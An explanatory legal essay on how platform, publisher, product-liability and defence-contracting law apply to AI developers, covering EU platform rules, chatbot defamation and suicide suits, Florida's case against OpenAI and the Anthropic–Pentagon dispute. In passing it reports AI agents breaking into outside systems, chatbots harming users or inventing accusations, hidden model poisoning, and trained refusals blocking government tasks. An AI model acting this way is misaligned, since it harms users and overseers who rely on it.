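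It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI must assess the risks of ordinary chat, such as a long conversation with a depressed teenager. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes OpenAI as saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service", which could support a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue for a wider one, because the DSA requires a company to assess its service and "related systems", and the chat function could be such a system. They also argue that an assessment should consider training data, since it affects the quality of search answers. The Commission has the better case on systems that search and chat share, because a fault in the model could affect both.

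AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is using its right to data to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. It has this right because AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. An unnamed Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT would have been classified differently if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is. The same kind of model can therefore be part of a search engine in one product and part of a platform in another.

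Search engine status may also bring a commercial benefit. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision lets some chatbots obtain Google's search data if they count as search engines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That law could later bring more duties, although Vermeulen and Lemoine note that its test is harder to meet.

None of this gives OpenAI immunity for what ChatGPT writes. The Munich court held Google directly responsible for its AI Overview even though Google Search was already a designated service. In the EU, a developer can therefore have the duties of a large platform without a platform's protection from liability.

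### Uber and control over the service

In 2014, a taxi association in Barcelona sued Uber because neither the company nor the drivers in its UberPop service had taxi licences. Uber replied that it was only an intermediary, connecting drivers with passengers through an app. If that was right, EU law would treat Uber's business as an "information society service", a category of online services that national governments have limited power to regulate.

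In December 2017, the EU Court of Justice ruled against Uber in *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain*. It held that the app was an integral part of a service whose main component was transport, for two main reasons. The amateur drivers would not have been offering rides without the app, and Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of those rides. Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the money, and could exclude drivers whose cars or conduct did not meet its standards.

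Each EU country could therefore apply its own transport licensing rules to Uber. In April 2018 the court held that France could prosecute the organisers of unlicensed rides without first notifying the Commission of its law. The immediate effect on Uber was limited, because it had already stopped using unlicensed drivers in much of Europe.

The court has not treated every booking service this way. In 2019 it ruled that Airbnb was an information society service, because hosts set their own rents and had other ways to find guests. In 2020 it reached a similar conclusion about a Romanian app that found passengers for licensed taxi drivers and did not set their fares.

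By this test, an AI agent that compares hotels and books one at the hotel's own price is probably an intermediary, like Airbnb. That would change if the developer chose the hotels, set the price and took the payment. A national authority could then require the developer to hold any licence it requires of travel agents.

When a hospital uses a model through an API to advise patients, the hospital decides whom to treat, what to charge and whether to follow the model's advice, so it provides the medical service and health rules apply to it. The developer still has considerable influence over quality, and it can change or withdraw the model. A court would have to determine whether that influence was decisive.

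A developer that offers medical advice directly to the public has a weaker claim than Uber to be an intermediary, because it supplies the advice itself rather than connecting users with independent providers. But the *Uber* judgment does not fully apply, since a chatbot's advice, unlike a taxi ride, is delivered entirely online. The advice could therefore remain an information society service even if the developer is plainly its provider. A country that wanted to require a medical licence would then have to justify the restriction under EU law.

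### Public services and what lies behind them

Platform status would have opposite effects on a developer in the United States and Europe. In the United States, it would remove much of the developer's liability for harm and impose almost no duties in return. The European version is more useful for supervision because it gives outsiders audits and data they could not otherwise demand.

The European entry test is a poor guide to danger because it counts a service's users in the EU. A popular chatbot with modest abilities could qualify, while a much more capable model with a few thousand expert users would not. The test may also exclude sales to businesses, since an employee who uses Claude inside an employer's own software may not count as a user of any search engine or platform.

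The Digital Services Act applies less easily to training and internal use. The OpenAI model that gained limited internet access in September 2026 was internal and had no public users to count. Even if the Commission can examine how training affects ChatGPT's answers, its authority comes from the service that OpenAI offers in the EU. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research for months before offering a service that the Commission could designate. The EU regulates models themselves under a separate law, the AI Act.

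## Publishers or manufacturers: is a model's output speech or a product?

When a chatbot's answer is the developer's own material, the developer cannot blame another author for it, and American courts can apply older law on publishers or manufacturers. The government can rarely stop a publisher in advance, but people can sue it over false statements. A manufacturer must pay when its defective product injures someone. Courts began to face this choice in 2025, mostly in early rulings that leave the main question open.

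### What a newspaper owes

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for Florida's House of Representatives. A 1913 Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply for free and just as prominently. The *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's reply, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down.

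The case for the law rested largely on market power. Few American cities still had competing daily newspapers, and almost no one could afford to start one. Chief Justice Burger set this argument out at length but held that the government may not tell editors what to print, even though market power had helped to justify a cap on grain elevators' prices in *Munn*.

Nobody in the United States needs a licence to publish a newspaper, and no agency supervises what newspapers print. Judges presume that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional. Publishers face penalties afterwards, mainly through defamation suits, in which the plaintiff usually has to prove fault. A private person must generally prove negligence. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly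 disregarded whether it was.

Publishers still have to obey laws that aren't about content, such as fire codes. A court could therefore call a chatbot's answers speech and still uphold a rule requiring developers to protect a model's weights from theft. Rules about what a model may tell people would be harder to defend, and many safety tests partly examine what a model says, such as whether it gives usable instructions for a weapon.

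### Why radio stations needed a licence

Broadcasters speak to the public too, yet they have needed federal licences since the 1920s. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticising the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time to answer. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld that order without dissent, five years before it rejected Florida's very similar rule for newspapers.

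The Court's stated reason was scarcity. Two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, and far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. The government had to choose among them, so it could require the broadcasters it licensed to share their frequencies. The FCC abandoned most of its fairness rules in 1987, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court refused to extend the scarcity argument to the internet.

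Advanced chips are scarce, and few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but one developer's training run does not interfere with another's the way radio signals on the same frequency do. The shortage is of money and equipment, much like the shortage of newspapers that did not persuade the Supreme Court to uphold Florida's law. *Red Lion* would offer more support for regulation if the government itself rationed computing power and attached conditions to each developer's share. Otherwise, a licence for AI developers would need a different justification, such as the danger of the models.

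### The developer's words, the user's or nobody's

The argument for treating output as the developer's speech is that the developer's employees shape it through training. They choose the data, reward some answers over others and write down how the model should behave. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI refers to the company's published "Model Specifications", which set policies for ChatGPT. Training a model to discuss religion politely is a little like setting the content standards that the *Moody* majority protected. The argument's weakness is that nobody at the company chose the particular sentence a user reads, and that sentence may surprise even the employees who wrote the policy.

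Sometimes the user is the better candidate for the speaker. If a tenant gives a chatbot five complaints about their landlord and asks for a letter, the letter is the tenant's speech, as it would be if they had used a word processor. This argument is weaker when people ask about things they don't know, because a user who asks who won a court case, for example, has no view to express about the winner.

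A model's words may instead be nobody's speech, because no person meant to say them. The First Amendment could still matter, since it protects audiences as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for any communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any.

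Developers have reason to be careful about claiming a model's output as their own speech, because doing so would give them protection from regulators but make them the obvious defendants when the output is false. A Munich court held Google responsible without giving it that protection when it barred the company from repeating its AI Overview's false claims about two publishers. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement but denied it free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced it, according to Security Management, a trade magazine. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, under the official text of the ruling, LG München I (2026).

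Older German cases had spared search engines from broad duties to check content, because the web would be unusable without search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich judges did not extend this privilege to the overview because links already help people find their way around the web, so users do not need the overview. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other German laws, and the Hamm case can go to the country's highest civil court.

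An American court would find it harder to separate the liability from the protection. The actual malice requirement comes from the First Amendment, so a judge who decided that output was nobody's speech would have to explain why the requirement should protect a developer. American defamation cases so far have applied the requirement without settling that point.

### Defamation without an author

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it responded that it could not open the document, but it produced a summary after he tried repeatedly. That summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that this was wrong.

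A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. This was summary judgment, a decision without a trial after both sides have gathered evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the judge's three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice.
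- Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm.

The judge also rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Accepting that argument would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

The case leaves much open because Walters was a weak plaintiff. He did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it. He also observes that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a defamation claim, suits like this have no future. The Munich judges, by contrast, held that the mere possibility of checking an answer did not excuse Google.

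Wolf River's lawsuit over an AI Overview will be a better test because the solar company claims real losses. It is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools generated false accusations against him, including criminal convictions, in 22 statements between August and October 2025. Google's legal department had received two letters from him before the first statement. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit (Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had seen evidence of what the disclaimers said and who had read them, and she had none.

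The Delaware decision is easy to overrate, because a complaint there survives a motion to dismiss if success is merely possible, and Google had agreed, for that motion only, to assume that AI output "can be defamatory". Starbuck got his figure of 2,843,917 people who had received falsehoods about him from Google's chatbot. Google objected that he was relying on a chatbot he accused of habitually producing falsehoods, but Adams would not rule out that the figure was accurate.

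The suit does suggest how a public figure might prove actual malice when no employee wrote the words. A plaintiff must show what the people responsible for the publication knew. They may know nothing about a particular falsehood until they receive a letter identifying it, after which they can know and fail to act. Starbuck will still have to prove that his letters identified these falsehoods and reached someone who could correct them.

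### Garcia and the defective app

Publisher law poorly fits cases where a chatbot injures someone without saying anything false about them. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida. The companies argued, among other things, that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025).

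In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbot to other protected media, but she wanted to know how it was similar. She also found that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. The constitutional defence was therefore still available later in the case.

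Conway treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where it was about the ideas a character expressed. Her reasoning was narrower than some accounts of the case suggest. This distinction lets a court avoid the speech question for some claims. In a chatbot case, though, much of the alleged danger is in what the chatbot writes, so a judge may find it difficult to separate the design from the conversation.

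FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the judge for a cursory treatment of free speech. The group, which defends free expression, argued in a brief that courts have long extended the First Amendment to new media (FIRE). *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by AEI, a conservative think tank, also argues that she was wrong. The history of films and video games supports their view, but people wrote the scripts for those.

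Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss and said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. The parties settled before a higher court could review her decision. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

### What a manufacturer owes

Since the 1960s, most American states have made sellers strictly liable for defective products. Someone hurt by an exploding bottle does not have to prove that the bottler was careless. The usual justification is that the maker can prevent the injury more easily than the customer can, and can spread its cost across all buyers through the price.

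Courts have mostly not applied this rule to books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that they had judged safe using an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, because pilots use them more like a compass than a book. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product.

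A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph could fall on either side of that line. It gives information, as the encyclopedia did, but the user relies on it as an instrument and may never see the facts behind the answer.

If a court does accept that a chatbot is a product, the victim can choose among several claims.

| Claim | What the victim must show | How it might apply to a chatbot |
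|---|---|---|
| Design defect: consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | A homework helper encourages self-harm |
| Design defect: risk and benefit | The dangers of the design outweighed its benefits, often because a safer one was practical | The developer could have ended dangerous conversations automatically |
| Failure to warn | The seller did not disclose a danger it knew or should have known about | Parents did not learn that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
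| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable one would have | Managers cut testing short to meet a launch date |

Strict liability is less severe in design cases than its name suggests, because a judge who asks whether a safer design was practical weighs much the same evidence as in a negligence claim. It differs most clearly from negligence under the consumer expectations test, where a developer could have followed every industry practice and still lose.

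Legislatures can settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises. The bill would also make businesses that deploy an AI system liable if they substantially change it or deliberately misuse it. The European Union has already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

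### Raine and the question of cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argued that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. An existing safeguard is strong evidence that a safer design was practical.

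OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Neither point would necessarily defeat the claim, since a product can contribute to a death that also has other causes. But it would be harder for a jury to decide how much one long conversation mattered among the boy's other troubles than to decide whether a bottle exploded.

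By early February 2026, a San Francisco judge had grouped twelve similar suits against OpenAI in the California courts, including *Raine*. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused them until a trial judge took over. These steps were procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product or had caused anyone's death.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is about his. On 13 April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who also decided the Meta advertising cases, refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state one (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He did not rule on the merits. The state case raises an extra difficulty because the mother's injury came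 through another person's crime.

Courts can sometimes act before an injury occurs. On the same day as Seeborg's ruling, another California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). That order was easy to write because it concerned one account and a woman who could describe the threat.

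### Florida's attempt to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly under a state law against deceptive and unfair business practices. The law applies to almost any trade, so Uthmeier does not have to prove that OpenAI is a publisher, a platform or a utility. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, states the principle as "No law has an AI exemption."

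Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous answers. Each wilful violation could cost OpenAI up to $10,000. He also brings product claims under both tests for a design defect. Under the test that weighs a product's risks against its benefits, he cites the defendants' own statements that AI could cause human extinction. Those statements are awkward evidence because a court would be weighing the dangers of ChatGPT as sold, and the statements are mostly about more capable systems.

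In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and to end some of its human-like features, such as first-person language (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

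In its motion, Florida relies on recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including the Hugging Face attack. The state also uses the company's calls for a slowdown against it, arguing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI answered that it wanted policies for the entire industry and "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

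An injunction like this would make a consumer law work almost like a licensing requirement for one company. A county circuit judge would have to decide what counts as a guardrail, who is independent enough to check it and when a new version is a new model.

Florida faces the greatest legal difficulty in restricting model development, which is also where its safety concern is strongest. The state law covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or supplying something. Selling ChatGPT to Floridians plainly qualifies, but training an unreleased model in another state may not. OpenAI could also argue that a ban on developing a model restrains speech in advance, which would bring the *Tornillo* argument into a consumer case.

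Uthmeier went to court in a month when Congress did little. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, while the White House relied on a voluntary accord with the developers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a similar general power against unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models, according to Axios ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe").

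An FTC investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. Its settlements can matter more because they often last twenty years and require regular outside assessments, with fines if the company breaks the agreement. A developer that settled could have duties that Congress never wrote and that apply before any harm occurs, while a competitor that avoided investigation would have none.

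### Insurance and the largest losses

Lawsuits have an advantage over most of the other categories because the money goes to the people who were hurt. They also make companies hand over internal documents that a regulator might never think to request, but no one inspects the model before its release.

Supporters of liability reply that developers who expect to pay for injuries will spend money to prevent them before they lose a case, and that developers know more than any inspector about where their models fail. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. The timing suggests that lawsuits and publicity have some effect, though the company may have already planned the changes.

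Insurance can strengthen that incentive by bringing in an outside inspector. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when explosions were common, sent engineers to examine boilers before it would insure them. An AI insurer could likewise charge less to a developer that passed an independent test. But insurers would find that discount hard to set because they have few past AI losses to base it on.

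In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed harms larger than a company's assets as the "judgment proof problem". Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It is worth $10 billion to society:

1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

A developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the same precaution saves it only $500 million in expected damages:

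1/1,000 × $500 billion = $500 million

If the developer cared only about money, it would not spend the $2 billion. Insurance would change this only if someone were willing to sell a policy far larger than the company's assets, because the insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken, so that the developer would pay while it still had the money. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. If that compensation were $1 million, punitive damages would usually be limited to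 less than $10 million, even for a risk measured in trillions of dollars.

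## Defence contractors: oversight through government purchasing

A defence contractor takes on duties when it sells to the government, without the injury that a product liability suit requires. The government can write conditions into its contracts and stop buying from a company that breaks them, so it can control its suppliers closely without a general law on what they make. The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Two years later, a disagreement over the terms of that use led to two lawsuits, and the courts reached opposite results.

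### What a contractor agrees to

A company becomes a defence contractor by agreeing to supply the Pentagon, or a subcontractor by agreeing to supply another company that does. No agency has to show that the product is essential or dangerous, and the company can usually decline the contract.

A company that will handle classified information needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then investigates the senior managers and looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. If a foreign investor could influence classified work, the company may have to put that work under government-approved directors who are US citizens. The ownership check could matter to AI developers that raise money from foreign state funds.

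Contractors must also protect sensitive military information that isn't classified and report cyberattacks on it within 72 hours. These rules cover the systems that hold the Pentagon's information, so a developer could follow all of them and still keep the weights of its commercial models on a less secure network.

The government audits contractors' costs because some military goods have no market price. Only one company makes a given fighter jet, so the Pentagon can require it to certify its costs and open its books. Congress exempted commercial products because competition is supposed to keep their prices reasonable. A model that anyone can buy through an API would often qualify for this exemption. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was also an "other transaction", a type of deal that avoids many ordinary purchasing rules. A frontier developer can therefore supply the military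 without the financial supervision that a maker of fighter jets has.

Apart from losing the contract, the main penalty is exclusion from future ones. An agency can debar a company for fraud or serious failure to perform, usually for up to three years. The company gets notice and a chance to respond. The ban applies across the federal government, and other contractors generally may not give the company subcontracts worth more than $45,000 unless they are buying an off-the-shelf product.

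In return, a contractor gets partial protection from lawsuits. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that state law could not make a military supplier pay for a design defect if three things were true:

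- the government had approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment matched them;
- the supplier had warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

An ordinary chatbot would probably fail the first condition, because the developer designs it and the Pentagon merely buys it. A model that a developer had retrained to the Pentagon's written instructions would be more likely to meet it. Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose would not help much, since it doesn't specify how the model should work.

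### The Defense Production Act

A company normally has to agree to become a contractor, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require any company capable of filling an order necessary for national defence to accept it. The president can also put such an order ahead of the company's other orders. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of orders a year. For example, if a cloud company had promised the same chips to a bank and to the Air Force, a rated order would put the Air Force first, and the Act would protect the cloud company if the bank sued over the delay. Wilfully refusing a rated order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

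In October 2023 President Biden used another part of this law, its information-gathering powers, to make frontier developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. The order imposed this duty in advance, whether or not a developer sold anything to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A further part of the law gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement.

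Whether the president can compel a company to supply a different product is much less certain. An order for Anthropic to supply an existing version of Claude, on its existing terms, before serving other customers would be an ordinary use of the Act. An order for the same model without the contractual limits on its use is harder to classify. The Pentagon could argue that it wanted the same product, while Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of what it sold. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would require Anthropic's researchers to make something the company had never offered.

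The government could argue that the Act covers even retraining, because it applies to any company "capable" of performing the order, and Anthropic is capable of training a model. But the Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, or one from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, as long as it treats its customers alike. The department can direct otherwise. In 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. The company was already preparing to make them, so no court had to decide whether he could have forced it to.

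### Anthropic's two refusals

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the mostly uncontested history of the dispute. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

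Military users had Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The usage policy prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding to.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and on letting Claude decide whom to kill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself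 the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that the military needed it.

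Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. When Lin first suspended these measures, in March, she pointed out that they barred, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026)).

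On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. According to Lin, the government had never applied that label to an American company before.

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, when it was worried about foreign components in military computer systems. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" could sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system, to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The Pentagon may exclude a supplier that poses this risk from providing technology for such systems.

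The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and defines the risk more broadly. As the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out, the risk is that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. An agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but it can delay both for an urgent national security reason.

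Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the newer statute, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Measures under review | The risk label, the ban across federal agencies and the order to military contractors | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
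| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Danger from Claude | No greater than from any other AI model | Built-in restrictions might stop it working as the military intended |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt, with a fair chance to object |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The Pentagon |

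Only the older statute requires an adversary, so the two courts could both be right about whether Anthropic fits the definition. But their accounts of the facts are much harder to reconcile.

### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

The Pentagon's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't do this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic has no access to it and cannot see what users ask it. A replacement model must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers before anyone can use it.

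The government did not dispute this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. This is a reasonable worry, because hidden behaviour in a model can be hard to find, but Lin noted that other software suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

The D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into its models through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". In the California case, the government repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some requests. Lin gave the incident little weight because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

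Katsas also relied on a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. He thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

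The judges were partly concerned with two kinds of restriction, trained refusals and bans in the usage policy. A trained refusal can stop a task immediately, whatever the contract allows. The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A commander who broke one in an emergency might cause a legal dispute later, but the breach would not make Claude shut down. The Pentagon's fear of sudden failure is therefore a better argument for testing how a model refuses than for removing the two bans from the contract.

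### Punishment for speech or for a refused term

The First Amendment generally forbids the government from punishing a company, even a contractor, for its opinions. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

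Other government conduct made her doubt that officials really thought Anthropic was a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the timing, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains. He thought Anthropic was excluded because Amodei had refused the contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it the $200 million agreement. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and they acted only when he refused the term.

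Katsas convincingly explains what started the dispute. Lin better explains how far it went, because a refused contract term does not explain why a company with a Claude chatbot should lose its own military business. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order imposing that penalty. The D.C. Circuit did not have to justify the order, since it was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 statute.

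The courts disagreed about notice too. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because it could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models. She cited *Hesai*, an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision that required advance notice for a firm the Pentagon labelled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit majority in Anthropic's case thought prompt notice afterwards was enough. Anthropic told the court on 4 June that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, three months after the exclusion, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

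Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards in the older statute. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but it used Michael's instead.

### What it means to "manipulate" a model

The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read the word neutrally, as operating or controlling something skilfully. A company could therefore be a supply chain risk whatever its motives, because what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

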